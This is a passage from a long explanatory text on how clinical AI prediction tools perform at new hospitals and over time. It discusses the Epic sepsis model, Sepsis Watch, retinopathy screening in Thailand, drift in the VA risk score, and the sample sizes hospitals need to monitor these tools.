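If the prompt does not mention the context, no model can pass that test reliably, because the same input has different correct answers in different places. This is a change in P(Y|X), as in the vaccine example. A larger or better-trained model would not remove it, but supplying the missing information might. Until then, clinicians are well placed to catch these errors, since they usually know the local setting and often know how their patients live. In the earlier rule, q is therefore high for contextual errors, so checking the advice remains worthwhile at error rates that would otherwise justify skipping it.

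## Validation at hospitals that did not supply the training data

External validation tests a model against all the differences between a new hospital and the training hospitals at once, including differences that nobody thought to include in a controlled test. Sepsis prediction is an unusually well-studied case because several independent teams have tested the same commercial product.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

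Epic Systems, the medical records company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version combines a patient's data using fixed weights and produces a new score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system.

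At the threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of its flags (12%) were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Sepsis was only slightly less common in the hospitalizations that the model did not flag (5.4%) than in all hospitalizations (6.6%).

Many of the correct flags would not have helped either, because clinicians had already begun treatment. Only 183 of the 843 correct flags were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to 38 flags to find one such patient.

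### Definitions, timing and hospitals

The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects more than the move to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by recognising sepsis at the same time as the doctors. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

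The first version also uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues measured how much such clues matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that they found an AUROC of 0.62 for all the model's predictions and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for only those made before treatment began. Cull and colleagues, who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, reported an AUROC of 0.83.

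The same model can still perform differently from one hospital to another. Researchers from three universities compared the performance of the first version of the Epic sepsis model across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. That would be a problem for buyers, since hospitals with the most sepsis have the most to gain from a working alarm. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these three characteristics, which tend to occur together.

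A 2026 meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, a health system in New York, found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. The meta-analysis covered 22 studies and 34 sites, but these were spread across five Epic tools, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, so the sepsis average is based on only some of them. The averages for the other four tools ranged from 0.62 for predicting missed appointments to 0.79 for predicting deterioration on the ward. For three of the five tools, including the sepsis model, the average was below the entire uncertainty range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies were of its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model adapts to each site.

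### The localized version

Epic released this second version in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, and each health system can adjust it using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it in live use on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. All four had adjusted the model to their own data, so this was a local validation at each system rather than an external validation of one finished model. For each system, the team chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

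| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms per 100 encounters without sepsis | 17 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Flags that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

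The team also ran the first version in the background, using the same patients and the same definition of sepsis. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, which is better evidence of variation between hospitals than a comparison of separate studies. The second version did better at every site. But Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed other faults, and Wong and colleagues did not test the second version without local adjustment, so nobody can tell from these results how much that adjustment contributed to the improvement.

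The four systems still differed after adjustment. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would catch fewer if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37. Although MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, its flags were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

The figures also exclude some patients. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan (60% of the remaining 70%). A hospital whose laboratory is slow in the first hour will benefit less from the model, however well it ranks the other patients.

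Wong and colleagues think the model recognises sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from tertiary centres, which treat complex cases, and a larger share of their sepsis cases began after patients left the emergency department. Patients there also stayed longer. The median Michigan patient received 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, and each additional score is another opportunity to cross the threshold by chance.

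### What counts as one prediction

The AUROCs in the table treat each hospital stay as one case, but staff receive alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for not evaluating performance both ways. When Wong and colleagues counted every 15-minute score separately and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. If every score above the threshold had triggered an alert, staff would have received between 24 and 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts, but most of those remaining were still false.

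The choice of patients matters as much as the choice of unit. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained second version of the model at the Mass General Brigham health system. It ran silently on 198,494 encounters, so its alerts could not influence who received cultures and antibiotics, which helped determine who counted as septic. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

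The overall figure was higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Ranking a septic inpatient above someone with a sprained ankle is easy and raises the AUROC, but it does not help a doctor decide which patients on a ward are developing sepsis. The AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

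The model's AUROC on the same patients varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to assess hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (on which the hospital had trained the model) and 0.85 under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. These differences are as large as many that reviewers attribute to a change of hospital. Under every definition, the model's flags fell far short of justifying treatment without an examination. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, 11% of flags were right, and no threshold raised that share above 50%.

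### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke's Sepsis Watch achieved an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960 at four Ohio emergency departments, compared with 0.63 for the first Epic model. Valan and colleagues concluded that Sepsis Watch was portable, with little variation between sites. But much of the gap between the two models may come from how the teams tested them.

The Ohio study covered emergency visits and used only their first 36 hours, while the Michigan study covered patients admitted to hospital. The results from Mass General Brigham show that emergency patients are easier to rank, and the Epic model also does better on them. Currey and Tarabichi measured an AUROC of 0.77 for its first version and 0.90 for its second in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* notes that its study did not show how well Sepsis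 Watch would work beyond the emergency department. Sepsis Watch's developers also took part in the Ohio test, so they could prepare the data as the model required, while the Michigan team was testing a product that another organization had built.

The two tools look similar on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), a measure that gives more weight to false alarms. The AUPRC averages the positive predictive value as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. It ranged from 0.177 to 0.252 for Sepsis Watch in Ohio and was 0.24 for the second Epic version at Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3. This comparison is rough because the AUPRC depends on how common sepsis is. A fair test would run both tools on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, as Wong and colleagues did with the two Epic versions.

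The Ohio result is still important. A model with its weights fixed in North Carolina ranked patients well in another state's community hospitals, which the first version of Epic's model often failed to do elsewhere. But the evidence is for emergency patients, so a hospital that used Sepsis Watch on its wards would be using it outside the validated setting. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* illustrates how much the services of a single hospital can differ. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that difference may reflect the number of patients in each service, since small groups yield fewer significant results. But only one variable, the blood lactate level, had a consistent association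 in all nine services.

### How often accuracy falls

Sepsis tools might be unusual, so reviews that cover many models are also relevant. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay et al., 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of the studies (15%) included a test at a hospital that supplied no training data. That share rose from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

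On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital, but the change ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Because a model's AUROC can rise when the new hospital's patients are easier to rank, a rise does not prove that the model is robust, nor does a fall prove that it is faulty.

Many of the 84 studies also cover the same settings. Most used the public American databases MIMIC or eICU, or both, and 36 used no other data. Repeated tests on the same records reveal little about how models would perform at the many hospitals that contribute to neither database.

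Reviews of imaging report similar results. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter of which lost at least 0.10 in AUROC. The 2025 review itself found a median loss of about 0.03, but it included only six studies, so it is weak evidence about radiology in general. In one of the six, investigators tested a program that detects neck fractures on scans of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity barely changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. That test included only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without.

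Small test sets often make it hard to tell whether a model performs worse at a new site. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained on Duke mammograms, using images from 58 women at Emory University and 207 women in a company's collection. The AUROC for cancer fell by 0.12 on average, but the original test set had contained only 78 images, and the confidence intervals for the different sites overlapped.

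One of the three models was designed to show how it reached its answers by comparing the edge of a mass with typical examples. Its AUROC for classifying those edges fell from 0.95 to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 on the company's images, and both drops were much larger than chance would explain. Yet the model still relied on the correct part of the image. This supports Ferrario and Loi's view that an explanation showing the right region is no substitute for a test of accuracy. A radiologist at Emory who saw that the model was using the mass would have had no sign that it had become much worse at classifying the edge.

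Programs further from routine use have the same gap in testing. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) found a median accuracy of 95.3% in a sample of 264 studies of programs that diagnose Parkinson's disease, but only 20 of the studies included external validation. Performance fell in external validation in eight of the ten cases that allowed a comparison within the same study.

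### When a good AUROC accompanies a harmful tool

Nearly all the intensive-care studies with external validation reported an AUROC, but only 54% gave a positive predictive value. This omission matters because a tool can rank patients as well as before and still raise far too many alarms, as Kelly and colleagues' mammography threshold showed.

The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge of 2019 was a public competition in sepsis prediction. Teams trained their programs on data from two hospital systems, and the organisers also tested them on a third, whose data no team had seen. The organisers used a score meant to reflect clinical usefulness. Programs gained points for timely alarms and lost points for late, missed and false ones, and a program that never predicted sepsis scored zero. At the third system, the predictions scored below zero, so by this measure the hospital would have been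 better off without a program.

This can happen even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a true alarm earns 10 points and a false alarm loses 1 point. At the original hospital, 5% of patients have sepsis, and the tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. At a new hospital, 2% have sepsis, and everyone's scores are higher by the same amount, perhaps because the patients are older. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.91 at both hospitals, but at the old threshold, sensitivity rises to about 85% and specificity falls to 80%.

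| Per 1,000 patients | Original hospital | New hospital, old threshold | New hospital, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 30 | 17 | 12 |
| False alarms | 48 | 196 | 49 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 3 | 8 |
| Points | 252 | −26 | 71 |

In this example, the new hospital can make the tool useful again by raising the threshold, although it will then miss more cases. To know whether to raise it, the hospital needs to count alarms and confirmed diagnoses among its own patients.

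### What a handful of sites can show

A hospital considering a tool often has results from a few other sites and wants to know what to expect at its own. The appropriate summary of those results is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the result at one new site with a stated probability. Their average estimates performance across hospitals overall, and adding sites makes that estimate more precise without reducing how much hospitals differ from one another.

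Let m be the mean AUROC over k sites and s the standard deviation between them. If results vary between sites roughly in a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here t is a multiplier that allows for the difficulty of estimating s from few sites. Under a common convention in meta-analysis, it is 3.18 for five sites and 2.05 for thirty. The 1 under the square root represents variation between hospitals, and the 1/k represents uncertainty about the mean. Suppose the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.05.

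| Sites tested | 95% interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

After validation at five sites, the tool could perform almost perfectly at the new hospital or nearly as poorly as the first Epic version did at Michigan. After thirty, the range is much narrower, but adding more sites would barely shrink it. Even with thousands, it would still run from 0.70 to 0.90, because the remaining spread reflects real differences between hospitals. Only information about the new hospital can narrow it further.

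The same formula gives a wide interval for the second Epic version. The four AUROCs in the earlier table have a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.046. With four systems, t is 4.30, and the interval for a fifth system runs from about 0.65 to beyond 1. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, which shows how crude the approximation becomes with so few systems. Each of the four AUROCs is precise to within about 0.01 because of tens of thousands of encounters, but those encounters cannot make up for having only four systems.

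The calculation also assumes that the new hospital can be treated as a random draw from the same population as the tested hospitals. Academic centres with research staff publish most validations, and a rural hospital may not belong to that population. Four departments of one health system are also not four independent sites. The Ohio departments probably shared many practices, so the small variation between them is weak evidence of how much Sepsis Watch's performance would vary between health systems.

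### Models that travel or tests that repeat

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this variation. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that developers rarely build a model for one hospital alone, so a model should be judged by its accuracy across the hospitals that might use it. On this view, a fall in accuracy elsewhere is a defect that developers should try to remove. Some evidence suggests that they can reduce it. In one of the studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, adding artificially generated brain lesions to the training images raised the AUROC on outside scans from 0.836 to 0.933. The models trained on data from several centres also tended to lose less accuracy, although six studies are too few to establish this.

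In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020), Joseph Futoma and colleagues argued against insisting on broad generalisability because it can lead people to overlook models that would be useful at a particular hospital. A hospital's routines contain information about its patients. A model that uses this information may help that hospital and fail elsewhere, but the failure harms no one if other hospitals don't use the model.

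Ben Van Calster and colleagues gave a statistical version of the argument in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). Patient populations and the ways staff measure and record things differ between places and change over time. A successful validation therefore describes the model's performance in one place and period and does not certify the model. In the same year, Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed that hospitals replace external validation with recurring local validation, before use and at intervals afterwards.

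For a clinician deciding how closely to check a tool's output, the local test is more relevant than results from other hospitals, since the prediction intervals show that those results leave local performance very uncertain. The results for Epic's second version also support relying more on the local test, since the four systems needed very different thresholds even after local adjustment.

But a local test can miss the same cases that the hospital's doctors miss. If a hospital counts patients as septic only when doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, as under the Sepsis-3 rules used in these studies, a missed case that nobody treated will not appear in the results. A model that overlooks the same patients can therefore still score well. A local test can also miss a shortcut in the model that still works at that hospital, which an outside test can sometimes expose.

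Small hospitals have a more basic problem, which is that they see too few cases of sepsis to test a model quickly. A hospital needs roughly 370 confirmed cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 in a little over a year. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study, both classed in the US as critical access hospitals, had 102 between them in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. At that rate, one of them would need more than three years to complete a single test, and its equipment, staff or software might change in the meantime. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in the model's performance during their study, but five and a half months is too short to show that a result would stay valid for three years.

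Such a hospital can combine its own limited data with results from elsewhere. Suppose external validation at many sites gives a mean AUROC of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a small local test gives 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05. The two sources are equally precise about this hospital, so the best estimate is their midpoint, 0.75, with a standard error of 0.035. External validation supplies the starting point, and each local test moves the estimate closer to the hospital's own figure. Hospitals can do the same with sensitivity and false alarms, which matter more for checking, but only if investigators report them for each site, using the same thresholds and the same definition of the disease.

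## Observation of systems in daily use

A local validation usually runs a tool on stored records, which are often more complete than the data the tool receives in practice. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a paper on software for running models inside a hospital's records system, compares performance on stored and live data for 12 laboratory prediction tasks. The models ran silently, and their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data. One possible reason is that some items that seemed available in the archive were missing when the model had to make its prediction.

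A silent run can reveal missing inputs, but investigators have to watch people use the tool to learn how staff and patients respond to it.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had developed a program that could in principle return a result in under ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

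*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses at 11 Thai clinics used the program. According to Beede's separate account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), the team visited the clinics regularly over eight months, watching eye screenings and interviewing the nurses.

The program gave no result for images below a set quality. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. It was trained on high-quality scans, while the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some pictures were blurred or had dark areas that might have hidden signs of disease.

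Abstaining on such images protects patients from a wrong all-clear, but it caused problems that a test on stored images would not have shown. The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they believed the eye was healthy and the trip unnecessary, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, concern about the time, cost and travel led some nurses to discourage patients from joining the study. The program also needed an internet connection, and one nurse said slow uploads had limited her clinic to 10 patients in two hours.

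These problems can reduce the number of cases a screening programme finds even if the software grades accurately. Suppose the software detects 90% of disease in the images it accepts but rejects 20% of patients' images. If half of the rejected patients attend their specialist appointment, and the specialist misses nothing, the programme finds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of cases.

The researchers later changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients a journey, but it returned some of the image reading to specialists, who were already in short supply.

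A larger study in the Thai national programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease in 7,651 patients. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some because of ungradable images or poor vision. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in a Thai multisite study. Specialists reread every image in the national study as a precaution, so the study measured the system's accuracy but did not test what happens when people check less.

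Who takes the photograph may matter as much as the software. The medical news outlet MDedge describes an American comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics. A hospital that knows only a program's accuracy on gradable images therefore cannot tell how many patients it will still have to examine by other means.

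### Sepsis alerts in the first Covid wave

Hospitals in the United States were already using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model when Covid-19 arrived. Even before the pandemic, the model had ranked patients poorly at Michigan. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the first Covid case, 953 of 10,159 inpatients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did (21%).

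Part of the rise in the percentage occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, there would have been only 953 alerts a day, or 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day came either from patients who were sicker than usual or from errors by the model. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts do not show how many came from each.

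Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid admission. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the episode as an example of distribution shift and calls the alerts spurious. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the problem to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. If so, P(Y|X) had changed, because fevers that once suggested a bacterial infection now often came from a virus.

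Wong and colleagues are more cautious, noting that more than a quarter of patients admitted with Covid in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care, so many alerts may have identified people who were in danger. But hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, and these might not have suited Covid patients. An alert could therefore correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong treatment.

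Michigan switched off the alerts without needing to settle this question. Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, says in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. Checking each alert protects patients from needless antibiotics, but the number of checks rose when staff had the least time for them.

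Hospitals could have detected the change quickly by counting alerts. In a hospital with 300 inpatients, of whom 9% normally trigger an alert, the daily figure would usually vary by chance between about 6% and 12%. The average across the 24 hospitals reached 15% two weeks after the first Covid case. A hospital at that level could have recognised within a day or two that something had changed, but not whether the alerts were wrong.

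### Drift over several years

Most changes in hospitals are less abrupt than a pandemic. Investigators can measure their effect on a model by applying it, unchanged, to successive years of data.

The largest recent study of this kind concerns the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to estimate a patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The VA built the version studied from 2016 data and began using it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of more than 5 million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the admissions and deaths that followed. They counted the 10% of patients with the highest scores as flagged.

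| | December 2016 | December 2018 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Share of those patients whom the score flagged | 48% | 47% | 48% |
| Flags that were right | 18% | 18% | 14% |

The score's performance changed little before the pandemic. By the end of 2020, its discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) had held up, with stable AUROC and sensitivity, but its calibration had failed. It overestimated risk by about a quarter on average, and by more for the patients it rated most at risk.

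The share of correct flags fell almost entirely because admissions and deaths fell. If the score had kept its 2016 sensitivity, 14.4% of flags would have been correct in 2020, because the VA flagged the same share of patients while fewer patients had an event. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, such as office visits and hospital stays, but the drift was no smaller. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect a change in how well admissions tracked illness, since a flagged patient who was as ill as before but avoided hospital during the pandemic would have counted as a false alarm.

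The VA also uses the score to measure the percentage of high-risk patients who receive palliative care. That percentage barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. Over the same period, the share of false positives among the high-risk patients who received this care rose from 61% to 69%, which a manager tracking only the overall percentage would have missed.

Discrimination can also deteriorate over longer periods. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Sepsis showed the clearest deterioration of the outcomes studied, with AUROC falling by up to 0.09. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the older model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had originally. A model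 adapted with unlabelled recent data missed about as many cases as one trained in the ordinary way on data up to 2016.

One might expect calibration to fail first, because a change in how common the disease is can make every probability too high or too low without changing the order of patients. The London mammography trial described at the beginning showed the same pattern: the AUROC was unchanged, but the threshold recalled far too many women. Two examples and a plausible mechanism do not establish a general rule, however, and few studies look for one. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) reviewed ten studies that used records from 2010 to 2018, and none reported how performance changed from year to year.

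Estimates of how often models deteriorate are also uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites an analysis by Vela and colleagues that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. The combinations came from several fields, and according to the review, the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will deteriorate.

### Tracking inputs and outputs

A hospital can monitor a tool's inputs, its outputs, or how often those outputs match confirmed diagnoses. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to do any of this routinely.

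*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, using a model that detects 14 findings. One detector reduced each image to a short list of numbers and tested whether recent lists differed from older ones. A second compared the model's output probabilities in the same way, and a third combined the two.

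The combined detector picked up the first Covid wave, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor the data as well as performance. They also simulated changes in the patient population and found that scores for individual diseases changed more than averages over many diseases, which were poor indicators of change.

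In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ran a similar experiment on 130,486 retinal images. Their best detector was a network trained to tell older images from newer ones, much like the classifier described earlier for estimating the distance between two hospitals' data.

| Study | Simulated change | New images used | Result |
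|---|---|---|---|
| Kore and colleagues | 40% increase in male patients | 500 | Not detected |
| Kore and colleagues | 40% increase in male patients | 4,000 | Detected |
| Kore and colleagues | More patients aged 18 to 35 | 4,000 | Detected from a 5% increase |
| Kore and colleagues | More patients aged 65 or over | 4,000 | Detected only from a 30% increase |
| Koch and colleagues | Images of insufficient quality | 150 | Detected every time |
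| Koch and colleagues | More images of lower but usable quality | 1,000 | Detected every time |
| Koch and colleagues | Different mix of men and women | Over 30,000 | Detected 79% of the time |

The number of images needed to detect a change depends heavily on the kind of change. A busy radiology department might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months. A small department could therefore notice a camera that produces unusable pictures long before it noticed a gradual change in its patients.

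Some changes that are hard to detect are also harmless. Koch and colleagues' disease classifier had a sensitivity of 66% for both men and women, so an undetected change in the ratio of men to women would have made little difference to how many cases it found. Sensitivity varied more by ethnicity, from 66% for Latin American patients, the largest group, to 54% for white patients, the second largest. The shift detector reliably detected a shift to white patients from a few hundred images.

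However, a drift alarm and a loss of accuracy do not always coincide. In Kore and colleagues' data, the detector responded to Covid while average performance held steady. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023), sudden changes in the X-ray machine's manufacturer or the patients' age set off the drift test, and accuracy fell in every case. An alarm is therefore a reason to confirm some diagnoses and measure performance again, as Kore and colleagues recommend. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because these tests can miss changes like that in the earlier vaccine example.

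Later work has focused on making these tests routine. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated two months of monitoring at 100 images a day. Its detector recognised changes such as a switch from adults' to children's X-rays, which are much more obvious than a gradual change in one clinic's patients. *AEGIS* (2026) combines a drift score for incoming data with rules for accepting or rejecting each update of a model. In a demonstration of these rules on public sepsis data, it rejected any update whose sensitivity fell below 65% on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. Testing on a fixed set can reveal a bad update, but it cannot show that an unchanged model has become worse for the patients now arriving. The paper does not claim that the model is fit for clinical use.

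### How many confirmed cases a hospital needs

Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 90% when a hospital introduced it, and the hospital wants to use confirmed diagnoses to find out if it falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size. If p₀ is the original sensitivity and p₁ the lower one, the number of patients with the disease whom it needs is approximately

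n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The values 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or 69 patients. Among 69 people with the disease, the tool would miss about 7 if its sensitivity were still 90% and about 14 if it had fallen to 80%. The hospital would raise the alarm at around 11 misses.

Most patients do not have the disease, so the hospital must process many more than 69.

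| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients at 5% prevalence | Patients at 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 400 | 3,300 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,400 | 11,500 |
| 90% to 85% | 250 | 5,000 | 42,000 |

The hospital also has to wait for the diagnoses. This may take days for sepsis, and it takes 90 days for the VA score. The wait is much longer for mammography, because a cancer that everyone missed may not be found until the next screening round. The British study of Google's mammography system counted cancers found within 39 months.

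A hypothetical screening service examines 20,000 women a year, of whom 0.6% have cancer, and its software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% overnight. The service needs about seven months to screen a sample of 11,500 women and another 39 months to learn whether the last women screened had cancer. By then it will have screened nearly 77,000 women, including about 460 with cancer, and the software will have missed about 46 more cancers than it would have at 90% sensitivity. Only about seven of those extra misses will have occurred while the service was collecting its sample. A larger service would collect the sample faster but would wait just as long for diagnoses. If radiologists still read the images, they may find many of the cancers the software misses, and their disagreements with it could give an earlier warning.

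False alarms also accumulate. A hospital that ran twelve separate tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If it tested twenty tools this way, it would have about twelve false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 1% per test would raise the number of confirmed cases needed from 69 to about 107. Feng, Phillips and colleagues recommend control charts in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022). These charts plot a measure over time with limits for its normal variation, and the hospital investigates when the measure crosses a limit. Wider limits produce fewer false alarms but delay the discovery of real changes.

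Flags are easier to monitor than missed cases because clinicians usually investigate flagged patients anyway. A hospital needs about 103 flags with known outcomes to detect a drop in the share of correct flags from 25% to 15%. These outcomes don't reveal which patients the tool wrongly cleared. To find those patients, someone has to examine a sample of the all-clears, which is extra work if clinicians have stopped checking them routinely. If clinicians examined one patient in ten at random, the hospital would have to process about 14,000 patients at 5% prevalence to collect 69 confirmed cases, and examining fewer would further delay any sign that more checking was needed.

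### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Confirmed outcomes can also mislead, because successful treatment makes a correct alert look false. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) notes that a model affected by this feedback loop is often called a victim of its own success.

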